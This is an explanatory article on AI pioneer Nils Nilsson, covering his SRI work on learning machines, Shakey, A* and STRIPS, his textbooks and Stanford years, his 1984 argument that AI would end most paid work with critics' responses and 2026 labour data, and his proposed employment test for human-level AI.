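# Nils Nilsson: his career at SRI and his views on the history and future of AI

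## What did Nils Nilsson do at SRI and Stanford?

Nils John Nilsson (1933–2019) was an American computer scientist and an early researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). He worked for 23 years at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in Menlo Park, California. SRI separated from Stanford University in 1970 and became SRI International in 1977. There he helped to build Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own actions. He also co-invented A*, a method for finding the shortest path through a network, and STRIPS, a program that plans sequences of actions. In 1985 he moved to Stanford to chair its computer science department. He wrote several of the field's early textbooks, a 1984 essay on how AI would affect employment, a 2005 proposal to measure machines by the jobs they can perform, and a long history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*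 (2010).

### Machines that learn to classify

Nilsson grew up in Saginaw, Michigan, and moved to Southern California at eleven. Stanford let him take a master's degree without first earning a bachelor's, and he finished a doctorate in electrical engineering in 1958, according to Stanford News' *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86*. After three years in the US Air Force, he joined SRI in 1961. Charles Rosen had come to SRI in 1957, organised an Applied Physics Laboratory there and become interested in "learning machines". Nilsson (1984) wrote in *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center* that this interest launched the group that became a major centre of AI research.

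The group's first machines were trainable pattern recognisers, an early form of neural network. Such a machine receives a picture as a list of numbers, multiplies each number by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the machine puts the picture in one class, otherwise in another. To train the machine, an operator shows it examples whose class is already known. The weights change only after a wrong answer, when each moves a little in the direction that would have made the sum less wrong. MINOS I had 72 adjustable weights, and its successor, MINOS II, had 6,600.

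Nilsson set out the mathematics of this kind of training in his first book, *Learning Machines* (1965). A central result is that if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, the correction procedure will find such a setting after a finite number of mistakes. If no such setting exists, a single layer of weights cannot classify every example correctly, however long the training lasts.

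### Shakey

In 1966 the SRI group began work on a robot called Shakey, named for the way it shook when it stopped abruptly. Nilsson was one of the project's leaders, along with Rosen and Bertram Raphael. ARPA (later DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for most of the work. Shakey was about the size of a small refrigerator and carried a television camera, a laser range finder and whisker-like bump detectors. A radio link connected it to the computer that ran most of its programs.

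The researchers made Shakey's surroundings as easy to perceive as they could. The robot rolled through a set of rooms with low walls, light floors and dark baseboards, among large boxes in shades of red that both the camera and the range finder could detect. Even so, Nilsson called its vision "really quite primitive." Shadows and reflections caused false alarms, and the software often merged two walls that met at a corner.

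Shakey's programs formed three layers. The lowest drove the motors and collected sensor readings. The middle layer held simple skills, such as going to a given spot or pushing a box, which Nilsson and his colleague Richard Duda designed to keep trying after a setback. If a box slipped off the pushing bar, contact sensors detected this and the program moved Shakey back into position. The middle layer used A* to find routes around obstacles, and the top layer used STRIPS to chain the skills into plans.

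### How A* finds the cheapest path

Finding a route past several boxes is a search problem. The program marks possible waypoints near the corners of the boxes, works out which of them a straight line can join, and looks for the shortest chain from the robot to its goal. Existing methods guaranteed the shortest chain but did a lot of unnecessary work on large maps. J. Doran and Donald Michie had tried heuristic search, which first explores the options that an estimate marks as promising, on a sliding-tile puzzle. Their method was faster but did not guarantee the shortest solution.

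By Nilsson's account of how the A* algorithm was developed, he suggested scoring each way point by its straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles. Raphael proposed adding the distance already travelled. Peter Hart, who had recently joined the group, thought about the method at home for more than an hour and concluded that it would always find a shortest path as long as the estimated distance to the goal never exceeded the true distance. Nilsson credited Hart and Raphael with most of the work on the proofs.

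The three published the method as Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. Every point n in the network, or node, gets a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. A* keeps a list of "open" nodes, those it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it takes the open node with the lowest f. If that node is the goal, the search ends. Otherwise A* "expands" the node by calculating the scores of all its neighbours and adding them to the list. If A* finds a lower-cost route to a known node, it replaces the node's old cost with the new one.

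A network of four nodes shows how it works. The start S has a link of length 1 to A and a link of length 4 to B. The link from A to the goal G has length 6, and the link from B to G has length 2. The estimates are h(A) = 4, h(B) = 2 and h(G) = 0.

| Step | Node taken from the list | Open nodes afterwards, with their scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 1 + 4 = 5; B: 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 2 | A | B: 6; G, through A: 7 + 0 = 7 |
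| 3 | B | G, through B: 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 4 | G | none; the search ends with a path of cost 6 |

After step 2, the search has reached the goal by a path with a cost of 7. It continues because B has a score of 6, so a path through B might have a lower cost. It does, so A* returns that path.

If h(B) rises to 4, although the true cost from B to the goal is only 2, B's score becomes 8. Once expanding A adds G to the list with a score of 7, G has the lowest score, so the search ends and returns the path of cost 7. Because of the overestimate, it misses the better path through B, which costs 6.

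The general proof is similar. Let C be the cost of the lowest-cost path, and suppose A* is about to stop at the goal with a higher-cost path. Let n be the first node on the lowest-cost path that A* has not yet expanded at its lowest cost. Then n is open, and its g is exact because A* has already expanded the node before it at the right cost. Its h is at most the true remaining cost, so its f is at most C, which is lower than the goal's score. A* would therefore have chosen n before the goal under its rule for choosing nodes, which contradicts the assumption. The proof also needs every link to cost at least some fixed positive amount, or the search could run forever through steps of ever smaller cost.

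An estimate of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, but it gives the search no direction. The closer the estimates are to the true costs without exceeding them, the fewer nodes A* generally expands. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also showed that, if the estimates are consistent with one another from node to node, no other method with the same guarantee and information can expand fewer nodes. Navigation companies and game developers adopted the algorithm, and in 2003 a games consultant told Nilsson that it was by far the most used path-finding method in computer games.

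### How STRIPS makes a plan

To push a box in a distant room, Shakey had to use several skills in the right order. The SRI group first tried to plan such sequences using logic alone. They used Cordell Green's QA3, a theorem prover that derived new statements from old ones by rules of inference. The researchers described Shakey's world and its actions in logical statements and had QA3 try to prove that a situation existed in which the goal was true. A successful proof contained the list of actions.

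The difficulty was representing what an action does not change. When a robot moves, the boxes normally stay where they are, but a theorem prover cannot use that fact unless somebody has written it down. Green's system needed statements that an object at one place remains there after the robot goes from a second place to a third, and it had to reason through them after every step. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Shakey's model of the world held nearly two hundred statements, and plans much longer than two or three steps exhausted the computer's memory.

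In *STRIPS* (1970), Nilsson and Richard Fikes, who had just come to SRI from a doctorate under Allen Newell at Carnegie, identified another source of waste. A single proof had to search through both possible actions and logical consequences, and a general theorem prover had little to guide that combined search. Their program took actions out of the logic. The theorem prover now checked facts about one situation at a time, such as whether the goal was already true or whether a certain action was possible, and a separate procedure worked out what the action changed.

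For that purpose STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions, by a list of facts to delete and by a list of facts to add. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, gave this description of going through a door from one room into another:

- Preconditions: the robot is next to the door, the door connects the two rooms, the robot is in the first room, and the robot is on the floor.
- Delete list: the robot's exact position, whatever the robot was next to, and the room it was in.
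- Add list: the robot is in the second room.

Everything else carries over unchanged, so no proof is needed that the boxes keep their places and the light switch stays off. Nilsson proposed this reversal of the convention, though Carl Hewitt at MIT had built something similar into a programming language about a year earlier.

To choose among actions, Fikes used a technique from the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. The planner compares the goal with the present situation and looks for an action whose add list would supply what is missing. That action's preconditions then become goals too. Suppose the robot is in Room 1 and has to reach a spot in Room 4, with a corridor between the rooms. To go to the spot, the robot must be in Room 4. It can get there by going through Door 4, but only if it is in the corridor and next to the door. The planner works backward in this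 way until it reaches an action the robot can take immediately, which is to go to Door 1. The finished plan has five actions.

STRIPS needed 123 seconds of computing time for that plan, 105 of them in the theorem prover, and every action it tried ended up in the plan. It also found a four-action plan for gathering three boxes in one place, a problem that Green's system had failed to solve in that form. Some plans included unnecessary steps. To turn on a high light switch, STRIPS planned for the robot to climb onto a box, climb off again, push the box to the switch and climb back up. The real Shakey could neither climb boxes nor work switches.

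More than twenty years later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) described their answer to the frame problem as "vague and flawed" and noted that others needed many years to give it a precise meaning. The program allowed only one action at a time, treated each as instantaneous and did not allow for changes that the robot had not caused. It also picked actions by their add lists alone, so an action chosen to supply one fact could delete another that the plan relied on. Even so, most research on automatic planning built on this framework for many years, and its way of writing down actions outlasted the program.

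### The end of the robot money

The group spent much effort on the problem that a correct plan can still fail when a robot carries it out. After each action, the PLANEX program checked which conditions for the rest of the plan held. It could then skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. In one experiment, the researchers asked Shakey to block a door in a distant room with a box, then put an unexpected obstacle in its way. Shakey had saved its plan in a general form, so it found another version and took a different route. In *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, a report to NASA, which also supported the work, Raphael, Duda and colleagues wrote that the control system was by then completely new.

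*Life* magazine called Shakey the "first electronic person". The researchers wrote in a report that the typical robot's world was "a dull sort of place" where even time stood still until the robot moved. They wanted to continue the project and had new ideas for planning in stages, from a rough outline down to the details, but ARPA declined and the project ended in 1972. The agency had begun to favour applications, and basic research on robots was among the work that lost support.

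Nilsson and his colleagues then persuaded ARPA to pay for the Computer-Based Consultant, a system meant to guide a person through jobs such as repairing an air compressor. The system had an obvious military use, and Nilsson later admitted that it was also "pretty much a continuation" of the work on Shakey, with a human in place of the robot.

He also worked on PROSPECTOR, an expert system that advised geologists on where to look for ore. Expert systems are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. PROSPECTOR's rules included numbers for how much a piece of evidence, such as a type of rock, raised or lowered the odds of a deposit. STRIPS, by contrast, had used strict true-or-false logic.

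In 1980 Nilsson became director of SRI's AI Center. Stanford News mistakenly says he led SRI as a whole from 1980 to 1984, but the Center was one research group within a much larger organisation. In his 1984 history Nilsson wrote with some pride that the Center, although not part of a university, often did more academic and more basic research than some of the prominent university laboratories. Most of its money still came from the Defense Department.

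### Two textbooks

Nilsson wrote two of the books from which students learned this kind of AI. *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (1971) grew out of the same work as his 1970 review, *A Survey of the Literature on Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, which has over 150 references. Both sort the field by how a program represents a problem. In the state-space approach, the program starts from one situation and applies actions until it reaches another, as A* does on a map. In problem reduction, it splits a task into smaller tasks and solves each. In the formal-logic approach, it turns the task into a theorem and looks for a proof. This classification gave the field a common vocabulary when most programs were described in their own terms, and it made search central to the field. Poole and Mackworth's much later textbook still refers readers to the 1971 book for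 the basic search algorithms, in its *References and Further Reading*.

By the end of the 1970s, AI had spread into language processing, vision, robotics and several other applications, and other textbooks gave each of them a chapter. Nilsson organised *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* (1980) by computational ideas instead, arguing that a book of its length could treat each application only superficially. The main idea is the production system, which has a database describing the current state of a problem, a set of rules that can change the database, and a control strategy that decides which rule to apply next.

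The three approaches of 1971 reappear as variations on this scheme. State-space search becomes a matter of control strategy. Problem reduction covers the cases in which the database splits into parts that the program can handle separately. Theorem proving is a production system whose rules are rules of inference. Nilsson added work from the 1970s on rule-based deduction of the kind found in expert systems, robot planning from STRIPS onwards (two chapters), and storing knowledge about objects in structured units instead of separate logical statements. The first book is mostly about how to search, while the second gives far more space to what a program has to know, which it expresses mainly in logic. The second book has no chapter on learning from examples, the subject of his 1965 book.

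His list of books at Stanford University also includes a collection of readings edited with Bonnie Webber (1981), *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* with Michael Genesereth (1987), and *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* (1998).

### Stanford

Stanford brought in Nilsson as a department chair in 1985, an unusual choice for the university because he was an outsider. He held the post until August 1990 and oversaw the department's move from the School of Humanities and Sciences to the School of Engineering. He had already served as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and he co-founded Morgan Kaufmann, which published most of his later books.

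His research returned to robots. Stanford University Libraries' *Nils John Nilsson papers* describes work on flexible machines that react to a changing world, plan, and learn from experience. In his "teleo-reactive" programs of the early 1990s, the checks that PLANEX had made between steps became part of the plan itself, so the robot tests its conditions as it acts. He also resumed work on machine learning, the field he had started in thirty years earlier. He retired in 1995 and kept writing.

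When Nilsson called Karen Myers in Toronto to say that Stanford had admitted her, she thought it was a prank. He was calling every applicant with an offer, and Myers became one of his doctoral students. At one point he supervised 18 students because he could not bring himself to turn anyone down. He urged them to finish their dissertations quickly because he expected major breakthroughs in AI within five years and did not want them to miss out. Myers thought he was right about the impact but that his date was a couple of decades too early.

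## Why did Nilsson expect AI to end most paid work?

In 1983, while still at SRI, Nilsson wrote a short outline on jobs and income for an August meeting in Laxenburg, Austria. *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983) includes the outline. Nilsson predicted that within about fifty years, machines would be able to do all or nearly all of the world's work, physical and mental. Most people would then be poor amid great wealth, he wrote, unless governments separated income from employment. He also claimed that people could live full lives without having to earn a living, and that the hardest part would be changing the economy without hurting those who lived through the change.

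He developed the outline into an essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (Nilsson, 1984), for the Summer 1984 issue of *AI Magazine*, the journal of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil and that most people should welcome this.

### From capable machines to a small wage bill

Nilsson's argument starts from the strong hypothesis that AI can come to do anything people can do. Earlier machines took over particular skills, and workers moved from farms to factories and from factories to offices. If the hypothesis is right, workers cannot move again, because machines can do the new jobs too. Nilsson wrote that many AI scientists expected machines to match and then exceed people's mental powers, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty" (by 2004 or 2034). He expected the full effect on jobs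 to take one or two generations.

Robert Park of Fairborn, Ohio, told friends who did not work with computers about that forecast. He reported in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* that they typically answered that the scientists had "been watching too much television." Park himself doubted that a machine would ever master a language as a small child does, by listening and watching, or do original research in AI. Nilsson replied that he could not tell whether Park thought the technical problems were too hard or believed that living minds had some special ingredient. He would not bet on either being a barrier. Machines have since become fluent in language, though they learned it from text containing far more words than any child hears.

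Nilsson's next premise is that AI will be cheap. His argument needs this because a capable machine puts nobody out of work if it costs more than a person. He then assumes that producers will take advantage of cheap AI, because they try to cut the cost of every input, including labour. He called this behaviour the law of reduction. A firm that keeps paying people for work that a cheaper machine does equally well will lose customers to competitors that use the machine.

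Lower costs can also save jobs, if customers respond to lower prices by buying much more. Nilsson's fourth premise, that demand is finite, rules this out in the long run. Joop Schopman of the University of Utrecht, who disagreed with much of the essay, agreed with him on this point, arguing that people already had more things than time to enjoy them. However, Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that for over a century employment grew even in manufacturing industries with rapid technical change, because lower prices led customers to buy much more. Later, lower prices increased demand less, and further automation cut jobs.

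People who have enough cloth can still spend their money on other things, but the last premise is that too few services resist automation to support an economy. Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida, another critic, listed the jobs that would remain: the caring professions, sport, craft, entertainment, and designing, overseeing and maintaining the AI itself. Nilsson thought such work could not keep most people employed. He concluded that the labour share, the part of total income that people earn by working, would become small.

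Others at the Laxenburg meeting were more confident that services would provide work. Roger Schank and Stephen Slade of Yale thought that AI would free people to spend their time on personal services, and they did not expect much unemployment within ten years. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University predicted that intelligent machines would create more jobs than they destroyed, though he feared a division between people who could profit from the machines and people who could not. The view of Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex was closer to Nilsson's. She expected new jobs in care, education and leisure but thought it unclear whether there would be enough of them, since AI could do any job in which human contact was not essential.

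### Where the saved money goes

An example with invented figures, not Nilsson's, shows how much employment would depend on services. A product costs $100, of which $60 pays for labour and $40 for everything else. AI takes over 95% of the labour and does that $57 worth of work for a twentieth of the cost, $2.85. People still do the other $3 worth. The product now costs $40 + $2.85 + $3 = $45.85, and human labour's share of the price has fallen from 60% to about 6.5%. To employ as many people as before, the producer would have to sell twenty times as many units.

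The customer has saved $54.15 and can spend it in different ways:

| What the customer buys with the $54.15 | What labour earns from the original $100 |
|---|---|
| Things that need no labour | $3.00 |
| Services that are 10% labour | $8.42 |
| Services that are 90% labour | $51.74 |

In the last case, labour still earns about 52% of the original $100, although AI has taken over almost all of the original work. Most people could therefore still have jobs even if Nilsson were right about the product, its price and the demand for it. Even his strong hypothesis does not rule this out, because customers may want a person for reasons other than skill, just as sprinters still have work although machines can outrun them.

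Economists now usually study the question by dividing production into tasks. Their central measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily producers replace labour with AI when AI becomes cheaper relative to labour. If it is above 1, producers replace so much labour that labour's share of income falls. If it is below 1, AI is a poor substitute for labour, so plentiful AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and labour's share rises. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves this threshold for one model of the economy. With the model's standard settings, labour receives 53% of output, and a 10% expansion of AI lowers that share by about half a percentage point while raising wages.

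*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models two kinds of affected workers, those AI can replace and those whose work complements it. As AI becomes more productive, spending on it takes a growing share of the economy, but the growth slows, and some workers of both kinds move into producing AI. Such models assume that some human work will continue to complement the machines. Nilsson's hypothesis was that, apart from the few exceptions he allowed, it would not, so the mathematics cannot show which view is right.

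### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the creators of the General Problem Solver, used the principle of comparative advantage to argue that people would have work even if machines were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 letters or inspect 100 parts, while a person can write one letter or inspect ten parts. If the machine spends an hour inspecting, 100 letters go unwritten. If ten people inspect the same parts in that hour, only ten letters go unwritten. As long as machine time is scarce, more gets done if people do the inspecting.

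Under the principle, people will always have something useful to do, but it may not pay enough to live on. If a machine can do an hour of a person's inspection work for 50 cents, an employer has no reason to pay the person more. Simon conceded that wages might fall below subsistence. Nilsson responded by pointing to the returns to capital. The machines' earnings go to their owners, so people's living standards would depend more on who owned the machines than on whether everyone had a job.

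Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, because the average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If output per worker triples while the share drops from 60% to 30%, the average wage rises by half. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level at which wages would be highest, so more automation should raise wages there. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. These findings favour Simon's view for the present. But once the share is below the wage-maximising level, further falls reduce wages, and Nilsson was writing about an economy in which labour's share had become small.

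Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin, economists who modelled the US economy industry by industry, expected a much smaller effect than Nilsson did. They estimated that automation would save about 10% of the labour needed to produce a given set of goods over twenty years. Total employment can still rise if the economy produces more goods, and US employment did rise. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, recently made a similar forecast for AI, which he thinks could displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

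### Why unemployment could be welcome

Nilsson observed that most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He gave an economic and a psychological reason why they still fear machines that would do those jobs for them. Most people have no income without wages, and a job also gives them purpose, company and recognition. Nilsson wanted to solve both problems directly instead of preserving the jobs. He objected to make-work schemes because they force people to perform unnecessary and usually unpleasant tasks to get an income. More than thirty years later, Stevenson (2018) made the same distinction between how people would spend their time and who would receive the gains in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*.

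Dungan doubted that free time would make people happy. He noted that Americans spent an average of seven hours a day watching television, and he expected those who still had to work to resent those who did not. He also accused Nilsson of ignoring pollution and the depletion of minerals, and of assuming that enough goods would end envy and despair. Nilsson denied assuming this and said that envy might even increase. He agreed that pollution and scarce resources were as serious as the problems he had raised. As for television, he was wary of telling other people how to spend their free time.

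Nilsson reviewed several schemes for giving people income without jobs. The most familiar is transfers, in which the government taxes production and pays the money out to citizens. Louis Kelso and Mortimer Adler proposed spreading share ownership so widely that ordinary households could live partly on dividends. James Albus, a robotics engineer, wanted a National Mutual Fund, a public body that would invest in industry and pay the profits to every citizen. These last two schemes would give people their own claim on the income machines produce, while transfers depend on each new government's willingness to tax.

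Schopman agreed with Nilsson that unemployment would be enormous, even though he did not believe that AI would match people at everything. He thought a shorter working week at the same pay would work only if competitors adopted it too. A guaranteed income, he argued, would weaken the motivation to work and strain the government's budget, and the owners of fully automated factories would not pay for it because they would move to countries with lower taxes. He thought only international agreement could work. Nilsson answered in one sentence that Schopman seemed to have no solutions of his own. That was hardly an adequate reply to the point about taxes, which is a serious difficulty for any scheme of transfers.

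### The transition, and whether to slow it

Nilsson thought the transition was the hardest problem and that, in a sense, it had already begun. He wanted leaders and citizens to prepare for it, and his suggestions included what Schopman called "a kind of social think tank". Schopman doubted that such institutes had much influence on politics.

Nilsson opposed slowing automation. He cited Albus's view that military conflict was inevitable unless higher industrial productivity made the world's fast-growing population richer. Jim Kornell of Santa Barbara, California, replied in a letter that poor countries would also need control of the technology, and gave the example of a medical expert system that Kenyan doctors could adapt to local customs and cures. Nilsson agreed with everything in the letter.

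The angriest letter came from David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania, who called the essay a fantasy. After fifty years of automation, he wrote, many more people had jobs than in the 1930s, but each round of automation had brought personal tragedies. He expected both employment and unemployment to continue, which he said was no comfort to a displaced car worker. He asked how often a factory's workers had voted on whether to automate.

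Nilsson took up the question about the vote. Would workers really vote against automation, he asked, if they had three options?

- Automate, and lose both a dull job and the income from it.
- Do not automate, and keep both.
- Automate, and use the higher productivity to pay people an income that does not depend on work.

Nilsson wrote that an election with only the first two options was rigged and that workers should not tolerate it. He admitted that technologists could supply only half of the third option and that the rest was a matter for politics. But the factory worker in Drager's letter did not have that option, and Nilsson did not explain how workers could get it before their jobs disappeared.

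Nilsson returned to Drager's historical argument in *The Future of Work*, a later essay for the magazine *Pacific Standard*. He accepted that automation would keep creating jobs but thought machines could do many of the new ones too. "I believe that this time really is different," he wrote. He expected lasting unemployment, especially among people with little education, and thought automation would soon affect lawyers, radiologists, stockbrokers and newspaper writers.

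He was also less sure of the remedies, and thought nobody had yet found a good answer to unemployment caused by automation. Repairing roads, bridges and schools could provide work until machines took over that too. For the longer term, he listed a negative income tax, broader benefits, shorter working weeks and share ownership by all citizens. He worried that the American political system would prevent such changes, and that some of the unemployed would turn to drugs, theft and gang warfare. In 1984 he had put more weight on what people might gain.

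### Jobs and wages up to December 2026

The law of reduction has not yet caused mass layoffs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The bank also estimated that construction linked to data centres had gained 319,000 jobs since 2022, relative to the trend for construction as a whole. Neither number measures AI's net effect, because the layoff count excludes jobs that companies stopped filling and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished. In June, Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects, and only a quarter of US workplaces use AI.

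Employers have been slower to cut jobs than Nilsson's law would suggest. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists predict another year of little hiring and little firing, while sceptics argue that bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If the sceptics are right, cost matters less to employers than Nilsson assumed. Briggs's explanation is that companies have historically waited for economic downturns to make the layoffs that automation allows. A recession would therefore be a better test of the law than 2026 has been.

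The clearest sign of AI replacing people is falling employment among those at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people with them, which is what Nilsson's argument predicts.

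In August 2026 the three economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data up to June. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, the gap for young workers had widened from 15% to 19% in a year on a simpler, descriptive measure. Employers had mostly reduced hiring rather than dismissed people, and the study found no economy-wide displacement. The cause of the gap is uncertain because part of it predates the spread of generative AI, and it shrinks once the analysis accounts for education.

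Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no comparable effect in a national survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not working in the exposed occupation but is not unemployed either.

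Drager's concern about displaced workers has some support. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's evidence that finding a job now takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over suffer most.

The US labour share has fallen, as Nilsson predicted, but AI can explain little of the decline so far. The share fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It fell again to 52.8% the next quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Most of the decline came before companies could use generative AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a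 record low*, that recent productivity gains also predate AI. Nilsson had expected productivity to accelerate sharply, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows a modest rise for the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, sees "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). His concern about the future is close to Nilsson's about ownership. Barr expects small businesses and the public to share widely in the gains if competition makes AI a cheap commodity, but he expects more of the country's income to go to the owners of a few companies if those companies dominate.

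## How did Nilsson propose to tell when AI reaches human level?

The 1984 essay depended on the hypothesis that machines could come to do anything people can do. Two decades later, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (*AI Magazine*, Winter 2005), Nilsson asked how to measure progress toward that point. He proposed the criterion that if AI has reached human level, machines can do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He also proposed a research strategy, independent of the criterion, which was to build one general-purpose system and teach it particular jobs instead of building a different system for each job.

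### The employment test

Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. To pass his test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines." *Robo Habilis*, a post by the Foresight Institute, a Californian technology think tank, reprints the passage along with Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs. Nilsson (2008) used the same sample in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, his slides for a Stanford lecture. He took the sample from a list of more than 1,500 jobs on the website America's Job Bank.

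The sample of jobs ranges from geographer to dishwasher. A paralegal's work is mostly reading and writing, such as finding relevant cases, drafting documents and noticing missing pages in a file. A roofer's helper carries materials up a ladder and clears debris on a site that changes every few days. A marriage counsellor listens to two people who disagree about what happened and has to keep the trust of both. Machines that could do only the paralegal's job acceptably would score one out of three on these three jobs.

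Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He pointed out that humans do all of those things.

That is true of the workforce but not of any one person, as Luke Muehlhauser noted in *What is AGI?* (2013), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He still preferred the employment test to three alternatives, including the Turing test. He suggested running it as a series of vocational exams, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. He argued that many unusually able people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with general intelligence could train much faster.

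Human-level AI would imply that machines can do most paid work, so failing the employment test shows that AI has not reached human level. Passing it does not show that any one system has, because a thousand programs, each built for one job, could pass without any of them being generally intelligent. Nilsson (2010) allowed for this in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build machines that can do what people do for pay.

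In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Ben Goertzel, a researcher on general AI, writes that Nilsson, unlike Turing, cared whether a machine could do useful things rather than whether it could fool people. In 2025 tests, AI did much better at passing for human than at doing useful work. Judges in an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations, according to *Artificial general intelligence* (2026). That autumn, the best AI agent in a test on real freelance projects did acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

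### Counting jobs

The score depends on what one counts. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three occupations, and machines can do two of them:

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Can machines do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 5 | $120,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| Paralegal | 15 | $60,000 | $900,000 | Yes |
| Cleaner | 80 | $30,000 | $2,400,000 | No |

The machines score 67% by job title, 20% by number of workers and 38% by pay. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann would call AI transformative once it passes his "Economic Turing Test" for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The machines in the table would fall short of that, although they can do most of the job titles. Nilsson's wording suggests counting titles, which suits his purpose because he wanted to know how broad a machine's abilities were, and the work of eighty cleaners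 requires no more kinds of ability than the work of one.

Nilsson also switched between counting tasks and counting jobs, though the two can give different results. If a machine can do nine of a receptionist's ten tasks, it counts as 90% when measured by tasks but as zero when measured by jobs, because it still can't do the whole job.

A machine's ability to match a person at an existing task may be a poor guide to whether it will replace the person, because new technology often transforms the whole process. A clinic that lets patients book online needs fewer receptionists, even though the booking page cannot greet them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, discusses this problem in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*. He also warns against giving machines human exams like the ones Muehlhauser suggested, because these were designed to tell one person from another and so leave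 out abilities that most people share. For example, a written exam for truck drivers does not check whether the candidate can walk around the truck.

Nilsson knew that many jobs would vanish, as making buggy whips had, so he proposed testing whether machines could do a job, whether or not anyone had used them for it. But people are bad at judging whether a machine can do a job without seeing it done. Bessen et al. (2020) describe how Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts which of some 70 occupations were fully automatable in 2013. The experts' list included accountants, loan officers and judicial law clerks, none of whom machines had fully replaced by 2020. A convincing employment test would need a machine to do the work, at least in a trial.

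Even so, Nilsson was right to separate ability from adoption. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models the case Simon described, in which people keep working for lower wages beside more capable AI. Organisations also change at different speeds. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* suggests that software engineers felt AI's effects early partly because technology companies are used to deploying new systems, while health care is slower. Job losses wouldn't prove human-level ability either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system can displace a worker because it is cheap and works at scale, without matching human thought.

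The marriage counsellor raises a different problem, because some couples want a person. *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* (TAI is transformative AI) lists therapist and sports coach among the jobs in which human presence is part of the value. It gives two reasons why machines will struggle in these jobs. Empathy and eye contact will be hard for them to imitate, and people will distrust them even if they succeed. Only the first reason is about ability. Nilsson required "acceptable" work without saying who must accept it. If couples could not tell the machine's advice from a good counsellor's in a blind trial, the machine would have the ability, even if every couple then chose the human.

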